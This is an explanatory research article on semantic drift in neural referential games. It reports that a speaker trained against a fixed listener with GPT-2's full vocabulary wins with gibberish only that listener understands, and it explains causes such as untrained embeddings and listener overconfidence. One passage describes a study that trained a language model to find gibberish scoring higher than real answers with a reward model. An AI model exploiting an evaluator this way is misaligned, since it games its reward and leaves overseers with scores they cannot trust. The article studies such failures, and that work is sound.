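# Semantic drift in referential games when speakers can use any word

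## Referential games and the ways a message can lose its meaning

In a referential game (or reference game), one player describes something and the other has to find it. Usually both see the same set of images, but only the speaker knows which one is the target. The rest are distractors. The speaker sends a message, the listener points to an image, and both win if it is the target. The game descends from the signalling games in David Lewis's *Convention* (1969), a philosophical account of how signals can come to mean something through use. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have put neural networks in both roles, some to watch a language emerge and others to build systems that can describe things usefully to people.

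A recurring obstacle to the practical aim is that a network that learns only from winning can settle on messages that its partner acts on correctly but that mean nothing to anyone else. *Towards Multi-Agent Communication-Based Language Learning* (2016) warned that a code may win the game without matching the semantics of natural language. Researchers now call this language drift or semantic drift, and both terms cover several different failures.

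Suppose the images are a red circle, a red square and a blue circle, and the red circle is the target. "The red shape" accurately describes both the target and the red square, so a listener can only guess between them, while "the red circle" identifies the target. *Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2021) uses this pair of phrases to distinguish an accurate description from a useful one. Whether a description is useful depends on the other images. If a blue square replaced the red square, "red" alone would be enough to identify the target.

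Referential games vary in the number of images and the length of the messages. In *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni, 2016), the networks saw two photographs and the message was a single symbol. In *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games* (Havrylov and Titov, 2017), the listener had to pick the target out from 127 distractors, which the speaker could not see, and messages could be longer. Blind guessing succeeds half the time in the first game and less than 1% of the time in the second, so a success rate means little without the number of images. *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (Brandizzi, 2023), a review of the field, describes other versions in which the listener must reconstruct the target or may ask for more information.

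### Tokens and vocabularies

A message, or utterance, is a sequence of tokens, each chosen by the speaker from a fixed list called the vocabulary. For each position in the message, the speaker's network gives every token in the vocabulary a probability, and the training program draws one. The number of possible messages therefore grows very fast with length, reaching 10⁵⁶ for messages of 14 tokens with Havrylov and Titov's vocabulary of 10,000.

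A token can be part of a word. Most large language models use subword vocabularies, and *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) introduced these to translation so that a system with a fixed vocabulary could handle words it had never seen. Its method, byte pair encoding, starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the pair of neighbouring symbols that occurs most often in a body of text into a new symbol. From the four words "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider", it soon produces the units "low" and a word-final "er", and it can then split the unseen word "lower" into those two. Frequent words end up as single tokens, while rare ones stay in pieces. The size of the vocabulary is the number of starting symbols plus the number of merges.

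GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of this kind. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues built its 50,257 tokens from the 256 possible values of a byte instead of from characters, so the model can represent any string. Wang and colleagues give the vocabulary size as about 51,000. A game about coloured shapes needs very few of these tokens. Its domain tokens, the ones that occur in true descriptions of the images, are words such as "blue" and "circle". All other tokens are out of domain, but the speaker may still use them. Wang and colleagues' central experiment compares a speaker with 15 tokens to one with the whole GPT-2 vocabulary.

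### The listener's rule and the speaker's reward

The listener in these experiments is a pair of encoders. One, f, turns an image into a vector, a list of numbers; the other, g, turns the message into a vector of the same length. The listener compares the two by their dot product, which is large when the vectors point the same way. Wang and colleagues write the probability that the listener assigns to image t after message u as

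L(t | u) ∝ exp( f(i_t) · g(u) )

where i_t is the image. To get probabilities, one divides each exponential by the sum over all the images in the game. Say that "the red circle" scores 3 with the red circle and 1 with each distractor. The listener then gives the target a probability of about 0.79. If "the red shape" scores 2 with both red images and −1 with the blue one, the target gets about 0.49.

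The speaker's loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

−log L(t | u)

for a message u that the speaker has produced. It comes to 0.24 for "the red circle" in this invented example and 0.72 for "the red shape", so training favours the more informative phrase. The same objective appears in the Rational Speech Acts framework, a theory of how people choose their words by reasoning about a listener. A speaker in that theory compares all the things it might say. White, Mu and Goodman (2020), in *Learning to refer informatively by amortizing pragmatic reasoning*, trained a network on the objective instead, with a small charge for length, so that it would acquire the habit without doing the comparison each time.

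The loss rewards the listener's choice and nothing else. No term in it asks whether the message is true of the target, or whether an English speaker would use those words. Dividing the top and bottom of the listener's rule by the target's exponential makes this plain:

L(t | u) = 1 / ( 1 + Σ exp( −g(u) · ( f(i_t) − f(i_j) ) ) )

with the sum running over the distractors j. Only the differences between images count. A message does well if its vector points from the distractors towards the target, however badly it describes any of them. The rule also leaves the listener no way to answer that it did not understand, because the probabilities always add up to one and g returns a vector for any string of tokens in the vocabulary. If "invoice Tuesday" happened to score 5 with the red circle and 0 with the other two images, its loss would be about 0.01, and the speaker would do better to say that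 than "the red circle".

Captioning, the usual alternative, trains the speaker to reproduce descriptions supplied by people or a data-generating program. It keeps the language close to normal but teaches the speaker less about being useful. White and colleagues tested both approaches on a set of games in which people had described one patch of colour out of three. They scored the speakers with a listener trained on separate data. That listener picked the right patch 67% of the time with a captioner that saw only the target, and 94% of the time with a speaker trained on a different listener's choices. However, a language model trained on the human descriptions assigned a much lower probability per word to the second speaker's messages than to the captioner's. White and colleagues could not tell whether these messages were unconventional but acceptable English or something people would struggle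 to follow. The scoring listener had taken no part in the speaker's training and still understood the messages, so they were at least not a private code.

### Learning through discrete words

Neural networks learn by backpropagation. The program calculates how a small change in each internal number would change the loss, then adjusts the numbers to reduce it. Backpropagation can't pass through the speaker's choice of word, because the speaker says either "red" or "blue", with no word in between that would give a slightly different loss. *Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages* (2019) names the two workarounds that most of the field uses.

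REINFORCE, a method from reinforcement learning, treats the message as a gamble. The speaker draws a message m, the listener chooses, and the program raises or lowers the probability of m in proportion to the reward R. On average the update follows

R(m) × gradient of log p(m)

where p(m) is the probability the speaker gave to the message. The method needs no knowledge of how the listener works, so a person could play that part. But a single number at the end of each game says little about which word helped, and the estimates are noisy when the possible messages run into the billions. Researchers usually subtract an average reward to steady them, and often add a small bonus for randomness so that the speaker keeps trying new messages.

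The other way, Gumbel-softmax, which Jang, Gu and Poole (2016) presented in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, replaces the hard choice with a soft one. In place of one token the program computes a weight for every token k in the vocabulary:

w_k = exp( (log p_k + n_k) / τ ) / Σ exp( (log p_i + n_i) / τ )

Here p_k is the token's probability, n_k is random noise drawn from a particular distribution, and τ is a temperature. As τ falls towards zero, nearly all the weight lands on one token, and each token is chosen with its own probability p_k. The weights change smoothly, so backpropagation can pass through them. However, soft messages can carry far more information than words can, and Havrylov and Titov saw success fall by up to 20% when they switched to real tokens at test time. They therefore used a "straight-through" version, in which the listener receives an actual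 token and only the backward calculation treats it as the soft mixture. This makes the gradient slightly wrong, though in their checks it nearly always pointed in a useful direction after the first 400 updates.

Gumbel-softmax usually learns better than REINFORCE. Havrylov and Titov found that REINFORCE typically needed five times as many updates, though it did better when messages were a single symbol long. White and colleagues' REINFORCE speaker did no better on coloured shapes than a captioner that ignored the distractors, and it failed to learn on the human colour descriptions. Wang and colleagues used Gumbel-softmax, which gives the speaker much more detailed information about its listener. For every token in the vocabulary, including those nobody would use for the task, the backward pass estimates how a little more of that token would have changed the listener's choice.

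### Fixed and joint listeners

Researchers call these methods communication-based training, or self-play. The term "self-play" is loose because it covers two different arrangements. In the first, a fixed listener learns from true descriptions beforehand and does not change while the speaker learns. White and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both used this arrangement. In the second, a joint listener keeps learning together with the speaker, and each adapts to the other.

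What the speaker knows at the start also matters. In Lazaridou and colleagues' 2016 experiments, neither the speaker nor the listener knew any language at first, and their vocabulary consisted of arbitrary symbols. One speaker had 100 symbols for photographs of 463 kinds of object. It used only two, roughly one for living things and one for the rest, and won 99% of its games. Nothing drifted, because the symbols had no earlier meaning to lose. By contrast, the two translation systems in Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, could already handle English when their joint training began, and the English deteriorated during that training.

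White and colleagues' speaker falls in between. It started with no language, but its listener had been trained on real descriptions and could not adapt to a new code. The speaker learned only from how the listener responded. This ties "red" and "circle" to their usual meanings, to the extent that the listener interprets them correctly, but does not constrain the meaning of tokens the listener never saw in training.

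### Structural, semantic and pragmatic drift

Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, sorted the failures into three types and proposed a way to detect each. Their terms are easiest to apply to the game with the red circle, the red square and the blue circle.

Structural drift is the loss of grammar and fluency. A speaker that sends "circle circle red red the" has drifted structurally, although a person would probably still pick the right image. In their experiments, a speaker without any safeguard produced "it is camping camping" and kept repeating "camping". Lee and colleagues call structural drift "syntactic drift".

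In semantic drift, the message works for the listener but departs from what its words mean. For example, the speaker might send "the green triangle" and the listener reliably picks the red circle, even though the message is grammatical and false. One of the speakers in the 2020 study used "tree" for the ground. Making messages look more like English does not prevent this. Lee and colleagues give the example of a speaker that must convey "2 elephants and 1 lion" and is rewarded for fluency, which might settle on a sentence about democracy. Havrylov and Titov similarly observed that when they tried to give messages the statistics of natural language, the word "red" still need not refer to red.

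Pragmatic drift can persist when a message is fluent and true. A person cannot tell from "the red shape" which red image is meant. But a speaker and a listener trained together may have learned to use "the red shape" for circles and "the red thing" for squares, in which case they will win every time. The listener gives the phrase a meaning that no English speaker would. Lazaridou and colleagues regard this as the most severe type of drift, and it is the hardest to detect automatically because nothing in the message itself is wrong.

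The borders are not sharp, and people can sometimes still understand a word that departs from its literal meaning. In the 2016 experiments, one speaker alternated between playing the game and learning the ordinary names of objects. It sent "dolphin" for a picture of a stretch of sea, and all ten people who saw the pair of images chose the right one. Overall, people chose correctly in 68% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Testing whether a word is literally true therefore doesn't establish whether a stranger would understand it, or vice versa.

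Researchers also define "semantic drift" differently. Lazaridou and colleagues (2020) use it only for a mismatch between a message and the literal content of the target. Wang and colleagues use it for any message that satisfies the listener but departs from the semantics and conventions of natural language, which would include broken grammar and private agreements. Their speaker had never learned English, so drift here means departing from the language of the descriptions on which its listener was trained. They test for it by checking whether other listeners, trained separately on the same kind of descriptions, can still understand the messages.

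## An experiment with 15 tokens and with 51,000

White and colleagues trained a speaker to describe coloured shapes, and its messages also worked with listeners that were not used in its training. But the speaker had only 15 words, all relevant to the game. Wang and colleagues, a team that included all three of the earlier researchers, wanted to know whether the success depended on that restriction. They hoped eventually to use GPT-2 itself as a speaker, and a training method that needs a short, hand-picked list of words would not work with a vocabulary as large as GPT-2's.

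### The shapes game

The images come from ShapeWorld, a program that generates test data. Kuhnle and Copestake (2017) built it to test whether networks that handle both pictures and text can combine words they know in new ways. The program makes a list of objects, each with a shape, a colour and a position, then draws them in a picture of 64 by 64 pixels, with some random variation in size, rotation and shade. It can also use the list to check whether a caption is true. Kuhnle and Copestake kept the vocabulary small and put the difficulty into the grammar, with captions such as "No shape is a red triangle".

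White and colleagues turned this into a much simpler referential game. Each game has three images with one shape in each. In some games the colour alone picks out the target, in others the shape alone does, and in the rest the speaker needs both. The 15 words include the generic "shape", so a caption can read "red shape" when the colour is enough. Only a few dozen descriptions are possible, so one of the speakers they used for comparison could consider every one before choosing.

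The speaker that learned from a listener's choices adapted to the game without any such comparison. Its messages were longer when the listener needed both colour and shape, and it mentioned colour less often when the shape mattered. It also sent single words such as "blue", which never occurred alone in the captions but which any English speaker could understand.

White and colleagues divided the training games into thirds to make sure that the speaker had not merely adapted to one partner. They trained the speaker and its internal listener on one third, and a validation listener on another. They used the validation listener to decide when to stop training, keeping the version of the speaker that did best with it. They trained the evaluation listeners, nine of them for the shapes game, on the remaining third and used them to calculate the final scores.

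### The design

Wang and colleagues kept the game the same and changed the vocabulary. They used 15,000 randomly generated games, each with one target and two distractors, so guessing succeeds 33% of the time. They first trained the listeners on true captions until each picked the right image in at least 92% of unseen games. Then they froze a listener and trained a speaker against it on a separate set of games.

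The speaker was a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a fairly small network that updates a summary of what it has seen and said after each token. It received all three images, was told which was the target, and could send up to 10 tokens. It was never shown a caption, and the experiment used only GPT-2's list of tokens, so the speaker got no knowledge of English from GPT-2. Its loss also did not include the small length penalty that White and colleagues had used.

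One group of speakers chose from the 15 ShapeWorld tokens and another from the full GPT-2 list of about 51,000. Each listener had to use the same vocabulary as its speaker, so listeners for the large vocabulary accepted any of the 51,000 tokens, although their training captions contained only a few of them. Wang and colleagues ran each setup ten times from different random starting points and averaged the results.

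Even with 15 tokens, a speaker can form about 580 billion different messages of length 10, far more than the few dozen captions. With 51,000 tokens, the number of messages is around 10⁴⁷.

### Results with familiar and unfamiliar listeners

Each speaker then played four kinds of game. The listener was either the one from its training or a held-out listener, which had learned from captions in the same way but had not taken part in the speaker's training. The images came either from the speaker's training games or from new ones.

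Crossing the two can show how a speaker has failed. A speaker that has memorised its training games, sending a message only because it once worked for those three pictures, will do badly on new games with any listener. A speaker with a private code will do well on new games with its training listener but badly with other listeners. A speaker that has learned the language of the captions should do well in every case.

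| Vocabulary | Training listener, training games | Training listener, new games | Held-out listener, training games | Held-out listener, new games | Token overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 tokens | 99% | 90% | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| About 51,000 tokens | 98% | 94% | 37% | 36% | 1% |

In 1,000 new games, the large-vocabulary speaker would lead its training listener to the right image about 940 times. It would succeed about 360 times with a held-out listener, compared with 333 for a listener that ignored the message. Memorisation can't explain this pattern, because the speaker's accuracy fell only 4 points when the images were new. The speaker had learned a systematic way to describe shapes it had never seen, but only its training listener could use it.

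With its own training listener, the large-vocabulary speaker succeeded in 94% of new games, slightly more than the 90% for the speaker with 15 tokens. This was also about as high as the listeners' success rate with true captions. Someone who looked only at the training listener's score would conclude that the larger vocabulary had helped.

Wang and colleagues treat 36% and 37% as chance, but this is hard to check because the units of the standard errors are unclear. Both figures have a standard error of 0.06. If that means 0.06 percentage points, the speaker did reliably better than guessing. More likely, the errors in this row are on a scale from 0 to 1, which would make them 6 points and put both figures well within range of the 33% expected from guessing. In either case, the held-out listeners got almost nothing from the messages. The errors in the other row are odd too, with the same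 value of 1.40 for all four accuracies.

The 15-token speaker succeeded in 99% of its training games with the training listener, but in 80% with a held-out one. The held-out listeners, like the training listener, had reached at least 92% on true captions, so the speaker's messages must have been worse than captions would have been.

With the training listener, the speaker scored 99% on games it had practised on and 90% on new ones. With a held-out listener, it scored 80% on both, so what it had learned about individual games helped only with the listener it had trained with. The fall on new games, from 90% to 80%, is therefore a fairer measure of its listener-specific habits than the fall from 99%. The large-vocabulary speaker's score on new games fell by 58 points.

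A speaker limited to words such as "red" and "square" can still develop habits that only one listener follows, because a closed vocabulary restricts the words but not their order, number or combination. Suppose that one listener, through some accident of its training, leans towards darker images whenever it reads "square" twice. A speaker that learns from this listener's choices can start repeating "square" to indicate a darker image, and another listener will probably not interpret the repetition that way.

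The length of training may also matter. White and colleagues kept the version of their speaker that did best with a separate validation listener, which would exclude a version that had begun to overfit. Wang and colleagues trained for 100 passes through the data and don't describe a similar rule. In the earlier experiment, a captioner that ignored the distractors scored 73% on the shapes game. The data and listeners were different, but 80% is closer to that score than to the listeners' score with true captions.

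### What a held-out listener measures

The test relies on two listeners that have both learned from captions in which "red" goes with red shapes, so they should respond to "red" in much the same way. They learn nothing about a word like "Tuesday" from the captions, so there is no reason to expect their responses to it to agree. A message that works with one listener and fails with another probably depends on something they did not learn from the captions.

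A held-out listener is still a poor substitute for a person, and it can overrate or underrate a message. It has the same architecture as the training listener and learned from the same kind of data, so the two may share a weakness that lets a bad message through. In the colour game of White and colleagues, the evaluation listener picked the right patch more often from one speaker's messages than from people's descriptions. The messages may have been clearer than the human ones, or they may only have suited a neural network better. White and colleagues call their listener "an imperfect approximation" of a human one.

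The test can also make the opposite error and reject good English. "Scarlet disc" clearly describes a red circle, but it is as unfamiliar as "Tuesday invoice" to a listener whose captions contained neither word, and a speaker that used it would score near chance. The test measures whether a speaker has kept to the language of the captions, which is much narrower than English. It is still used, and Denamganaï (2026) applied a version of it to language models in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*.

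### The messages and the overlap score

In this case the messages rule out the charitable explanation. Wang and colleagues print three messages from the large-vocabulary speaker for each of two games. For the caption "red shape", the speaker sent "suppressed suppressed Mix", "suppressed Pagan Mix Mix" and "Pagan Mix". For "gray shape", it sent "ESEESE FDAWHAT", "Macedichickarios" and "Macedichick". The strange spellings come from subword tokens that run together when printed.

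The messages are nonsense to a person, but they aren't random. "Mix" occurs in all three messages for the red target and "Maced" begins two of those for the grey one, while no word or piece appears in both sets. One would expect this from a code that distinguishes the two targets, though six messages are far too few to work out what each token contributes. The messages also have no grammar left, so they show structural drift as well as semantic drift. Wang and colleagues print no messages from the 15-token speaker, so readers cannot see what its listener-specific habits looked like.

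Token overlap, the share of a speaker's tokens that also occur in ShapeWorld captions, measures how much the language has changed. It is 1.0% for the large vocabulary, with a standard error of 0.6 points, and zero for most messages. A speaker that drew tokens at random from the whole vocabulary would hit one of the 15 domain tokens about once in 3,400 draws, or 0.03% of the time. Training had therefore moved the speaker hardly any closer to the words its listener could interpret, even though those words would have worked.

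The speaker with the small vocabulary had no other tokens to use and would have scored 100% before its first update, so its score is not evidence of what it learned.

Token overlap also ignores whether a message is true. Wang and colleagues point out that "red green shape" gets full marks even when the target is simply red, because it contains only domain tokens. A speaker that consistently swapped "red" and "blue" would get full marks too, although a held-out listener would catch the swap because its captions had fixed the two meanings. "Scarlet disc" would score zero because neither word is a domain token. Wang and colleagues kept the measure because they were studying drift towards words from outside the domain, and they found it more useful than alternatives such as counting shared sequences of tokens.

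Wang and colleagues also tried a measure that gives some credit for related words. It uses GloVe, a published set of word vectors in which words that appear in similar contexts lie close together. They added up the vectors of the words in each message and measured how far the sum lay from that of the true caption. The average distance was 9.2 for the 15-token speaker and 13.0 for the large-vocabulary speaker trained with a single listener. Because the large-vocabulary speaker often repeats itself, which can distort a sum, they also compared first words alone and got 6.4 and 8.7. Both results agree with token overlap but add fairly little to it, since the spread around each average for the sums is about 3.7, nearly as large as the difference between them. A small distance also doesn't show that a message is true, because the vectors for "blue" and "red" lie close together.

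### Size and unfamiliarity

The large vocabulary is about 3,400 times the size of the small one, and almost all the added tokens are unfamiliar to the listener. Because size and unfamiliarity changed together, the experiment can't show which of them caused the drift. Wang and colleagues describe the problem as one that appears "by increasing the size of the vocabulary", but they attribute it to the listener's overconfidence about messages unlike its training captions. If they are right, a vocabulary of 51,000 tokens that the listener had properly learned should cause far less drift.

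Two experiments that Wang and colleagues do not report would help to separate the causes. One would add a few unfamiliar tokens to the original 15, leaving the vocabulary small. If the speaker still drifted, vocabulary size could not be the main reason. The other would keep a large vocabulary but train the listener on descriptions that used most of it.

The colour game of White and colleagues comes closest to the second. Its vocabulary of about 1,400 tokens is more than 90 times the size of the ShapeWorld list, but the listeners learned from the same human descriptions that supplied those tokens. The speaker's messages were unusually worded but still reached 94% with a separately trained listener. Evidently, a vocabulary can be much larger without producing a private code, as long as the listener has some experience of the words.

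This supports unfamiliarity as the explanation but does not prove it. The colour vocabulary was still less than a thirtieth the size of GPT-2's, the task was different, and the 94% comes from a single evaluation listener. White and colleagues' stopping rule may also have kept the speaker from drifting further.

A large vocabulary could also increase the effect of unfamiliar tokens. If a vocabulary contains three tokens that the listener never learned, perhaps none of them will push the listener strongly towards red shapes. Among 50,000 such tokens, some very likely will, and the speaker needs only a few. In that case neither size nor unfamiliarity alone would produce the full effect, and the number of unfamiliar tokens would be the useful quantity to vary.

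The larger vocabulary also came with GPT-2's tokenizer, which can split a shape's name into pieces, so the large-vocabulary listeners may have had to learn some names as sequences of tokens. This probably mattered little, since they also reached at least 92% on true captions. Wang and colleagues have published their code and trained listeners, and the networks are small by current standards, so a run with, for example, 15 familiar and 100 unfamiliar tokens would take little compute.

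## Why a listener is confident about words it never learned

Wang and colleagues measured the overconfidence that they blame for the drift, but said little about its cause. One possible explanation, inferred from how these networks store words, is that most tokens in the large vocabulary keep their random initial values, and the speaker finds the ones that happen to work. Wang and colleagues neither state nor test this explanation.

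### Entropy, calibration and the overlap test

Entropy measures how evenly a listener spreads its probability over the images:

H = −Σ p_i ln p_i

where p_i is the probability of image i. The entropy is zero when one image has all the probability. With three images it is highest when each has one third, and it then equals ln 3, or 1.10 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms).

Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. When a well-calibrated listener gives its chosen image a probability of 80%, it is right about 80% of the time, while an overconfident listener is right less often. Entropy alone can't measure calibration, because it doesn't depend on whether the choice was correct.

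Wang and colleagues measured their listeners' entropy on three kinds of message. The first was true captions, which had 100% token overlap. The second came from a speaker trained with an ensemble of listeners and consisted largely of repeated shape and colour words, with 51.6% overlap. The third consisted of messages with no overlap, taken from a speaker that had drifted while training with a single listener. An ideal listener would have zero entropy on the captions and the maximum 1.10 nats on the drifted messages, since nothing in its training favours one image over another. But the single listener had very low entropy on the drifted messages, so it was nearly certain of its choice.

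Training helps explain this confidence, because it rewarded the speaker for messages that make a listener certain. Wang and colleagues don't say whether they tested the same listener that the speaker had trained with. If they did, the low entropy is almost inevitable. However, a listener with dropout, which their code trains separately, was nearly as certain, so the confidence probably isn't limited to the speaker's own partner.

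"Poorly calibrated" also has an unusual meaning here. The training listener is confident about its own speaker's messages and picks the right image in 94% of new games, so it is well calibrated in the ordinary sense. Its confidence is excessive only relative to the captions, from which it learned nothing about these tokens. A held-out listener that was equally confident about the same messages would be overconfident in the ordinary sense too, because it would be right only about a third of the time.

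### Probabilities that must add up to one

Because its probabilities must add up to one, the listener can express ignorance only by giving every image the same score, and a nonsense message will rarely produce equal scores by accident. Suppose that a familiar phrase and a nonsense token get these scores with the three images:

| Message | Scores | Probability of the first image | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
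| "red circle" | 6, 1, 1 | 98.7% | 0.08 nats |
| A nonsense token | 4, −1, 0 | 97.6% | 0.13 nats |

The listener is about 98% confident in both cases. The nonsense token's top score is lower, but that doesn't reduce the listener's confidence, which depends only on the differences between the images' scores.

Training doesn't correct this. In every training game the caption describes one of the images, and the loss falls when the listener gives that image more probability. A listener can learn from these games that "red shape" is ambiguous when two of the shapes are red, because sometimes one is the target and sometimes the other, but it can't learn to score the images equally when a word is unknown, because the training captions never contain an unknown word. The listener's rule is called a softmax, and *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) collects statements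 from papers published between 2017 and 2024 that make the same distinction. According to those papers, softmax probabilities can reflect ambiguity in the data but don't show that an input is unfamiliar to the model.

Familiar words can produce the same overconfidence. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly deleted the least important word from a question for as long as the model's answer stayed the same. They reduced "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to "did", and the model's confidence in its original answer rose from 0.78 to 0.91. People who saw only the shortened questions scored 32 on the task, compared with 81 for the full ones. Feng and colleagues' explanation is that nobody had trained the models to be unsure about such input. When they added that training, accuracy on ordinary questions hardly changed,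 and questions could be cut only to an average of 5.0 words, instead of 2.3, before the answer changed.

Giving a model an explicit way to decline does not ensure that it will. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) let five vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, choose "unknown". None ever chose it when there was no picture, although two chose it about 80% of the time when the picture was covered in heavy noise. In *OneScene-Bench* (2026), three models never refused to answer when the images were missing. A fourth, Gemma-4-31B, refused 293 of 300 questions about spatial reasoning but only 21 of 700 about counting.

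Language models vary just as much in tests without pictures. Arena, which publishes comparisons of AI models, reports on a test of 100 nonsense questions built from real technical terms. The share that a model clearly rejected ranged from 2% to 91% across 88 configurations, including the since-superseded GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Larger models tended to do better, but size explained only part of the difference, and more reasoning often made the results worse. Arena concludes that developers can train models to reject nonsense. These models are far larger than a ShapeWorld listener, so the comparison is loose, but the results agree with what Feng and colleagues found in small models.

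### Word vectors that training never changes

The listener's language encoder begins with a table with one row per token. In Wang and colleagues' listeners, each row is a vector of 512 numbers. The encoder looks up the row for each token in the message and passes it to a GRU, whose final state becomes the message vector that the listener compares with the images. The rows start out random, and training adjusts them.

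If a token doesn't occur in a message, its row has no effect on the loss, so the gradient for that row is zero. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) describes how, in language models that keep a separate table for their input, the row for such a token stays at its initial value, or shrinks towards zero if the training includes weight decay, which pulls every number slightly towards zero at each step.

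The listener's table has a row of 512 numbers for each of about 51,000 tokens, or around 26 million numbers in total. The captions use about 15 tokens, perhaps a few more if GPT-2's tokenizer splits some words, so training adjusts roughly 8,000 numbers, or 0.03% of the table. Wang and colleagues mention no weight decay and don't state how they set the initial values. PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks, by default draws each number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If they used that default, the row for "Tuesday" held the same 512 random numbers after training as before.

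A random row has a length of about 23, the same as the row for "red" had at the start, and nothing in the table marks which rows the listener has learned. Suppose training has made the encoder sensitive to one direction in the 512-dimensional space, so that the further a row lies along it, the more the listener favours red images. A random row's position along any fixed direction is itself a draw from the standard normal distribution. "Tuesday" might come out at −0.3 and "invoice" at 1.9, in which case this listener treats "invoice" as a weak version of "red", purely by chance. A real encoder is more complicated, because it isn't linear and the order of tokens matters, but an untrained token still gets definite scores.

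Large language models have similar tokens in much smaller numbers. Researchers call them glitch tokens, the best known being " SolidGoldMagikarp", an entry in GPT-2's vocabulary that begins with a space. They arise when developers build the list of tokens from one body of text and train the model on another. Land and Bartolo picked out about 1,000 suspicious tokens in each of two models with vocabularies about the size of GPT-2's, then tested whether the models could repeat them when prompted. They confirmed 200 tokens as under-trained in GPT-J, which took its vocabulary from GPT-2 but learned from different text, and 10 in GPT-NeoX, whose vocabulary came from its own training text. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) found that many of GPT-2's known glitch tokens never occur in OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages with 9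 billion tokens.

Models still have this problem. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could repeat, spell and count the characters of every token in their vocabularies. In Llama-3.1-8B, 17% of tokens failed at least one test, and in Qwen3.8-27B, 12% did. These tests catch much more than untrained tokens, since a model may miscount the letters of an ordinary word. The researchers then left the models unchanged and replaced each faulty token with other tokens that spell the same text. On average across ten models, 85% of the faulty tokens then passed. One model had described "fortawesome", the name of an icon library, as a game about building forts, but it gave a relevant answer when the name was split into different tokens. The text was the same in both cases, so the fault must lie in how the model handles that token.

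These studies show that a model can go badly wrong on tokens it has barely learned, but not that it becomes more confident. They also concern only a small part of each vocabulary, whereas almost all of the ShapeWorld listener's vocabulary is untrained.

### Random nonsense and selected nonsense

If most tokens are untrained, the listener might be confident about any nonsense, but the evidence for this is mixed. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) shows that a common type of network is almost always highly confident about input far enough from its training data. The proof doesn't carry over directly to these listeners. It covers networks built from simple units whose output can grow without limit, whereas the unfamiliar input in a referential game passes through a GRU, which keeps its internal values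 between −1 and 1.

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found the opposite tendency in eight datasets. As the input became stranger, the networks' predictions usually moved towards the single answer that would be best without seeing the input. In a game with three images, that answer is a probability of one third for each image, which is what an ideal listener would give. They suggest that strange input fits poorly with the few directions a network has learned to use, so its signal fades from layer to layer. Something similar could happen with untrained tokens, because a random vector of 512 numbers is nearly at right angles to any given direction. A listener given random tokens might therefore be fairly unsure much of the time.

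Kang and colleagues also describe an exception, which applies to the speaker's messages. When they altered images of handwritten digits to mislead a classifier, its predictions were further from the cautious answer than for ordinary digits, and the signals inside the network were larger. The speaker's messages are like these altered images because training selects them for their effect on the listener.

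In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026), Zhang, Huo and colleagues measured how much difference selection makes. They studied reward models, networks that score a chatbot's answers and so guide its training, much as the listener guides the speaker. A leading reward model gave random gibberish an average score of −3.4 and GPT-5's answers +17.5. They then trained a language model to find gibberish that scored high. Its gibberish averaged +33.6 with one training procedure and +43.8 with a second, and every response from the second scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same question.

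A reward model doesn't have to divide 100% among several options, so it can give everything a bad score. It did give random gibberish bad scores, but the search still found exceptions. An extra "none of these" answer might therefore help less in a referential game than one would hope. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that a suitable extra class stops confidence from growing without limit far from the data. But the speaker only needs to find a message that works, and it doesn't have to go infinitely far to do that. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used an evolutionary search to produce patterns that looked like static but that a classifier labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence. When they retrained the classifier with a separate class for such patterns,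 the search found new ones that fooled it, even after many rounds of retraining.

### How far the speaker can search

Gumbel-softmax gives the speaker a gradient for every token in the vocabulary, so it can find useful tokens without trial and error. Feng and colleagues used the same kind of gradient to rank the words in a question, and this led them to delete the same words as testing each one separately. Wang and colleagues trained their speaker with about 47,000 of these gradient updates, each on a batch of 32 games.

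A simple model shows why vocabulary size matters. Suppose each untrained token gives the target a lead over both distractors, and these leads are independent draws from the standard normal distribution. The speaker can choose the token with the largest lead.

| Untrained tokens to choose from | Average lead of the best token | Probability the listener gives the target |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1.7 | 73% |
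| 100 | 2.5 | 86% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 92% |
| 51,000 | 4.2 | 97% |

The percentages assume that one standard deviation equals one unit of score, but it could be more or less in a real listener. The pattern is more reliable than the numbers. The best token's score rises slowly as tokens are added, so most of the improvement comes from the first few hundred. If the model is roughly right, adding even 100 unfamiliar tokens to the 15 familiar ones should cause noticeable drift.

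It also suggests why the speaker doesn't find the real words, which would have worked just as well. For a red target, only one token in the vocabulary is "red", but out of 51,000 random draws from a standard normal distribution, nearly 1,200 are above 2 and about 70 are above 3. A speaker that starts with no language is much more likely to begin with one of these accidental substitutes than with "red". Once a few of them work together, the loss is low and the speaker has little to gain from switching to English.

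The speaker can also combine tokens. If the scores of all ten-token messages were independent standard normal draws, the best of the 6 × 10¹¹ messages in the small vocabulary would be about 7 standard deviations above the average, and the best of the 10⁴⁷ in the large one about 14.5. These figures are too high, because messages that share tokens will have similar scores. But they show that even a speaker limited to 15 familiar words has a lot of room to develop habits that suit only one listener.

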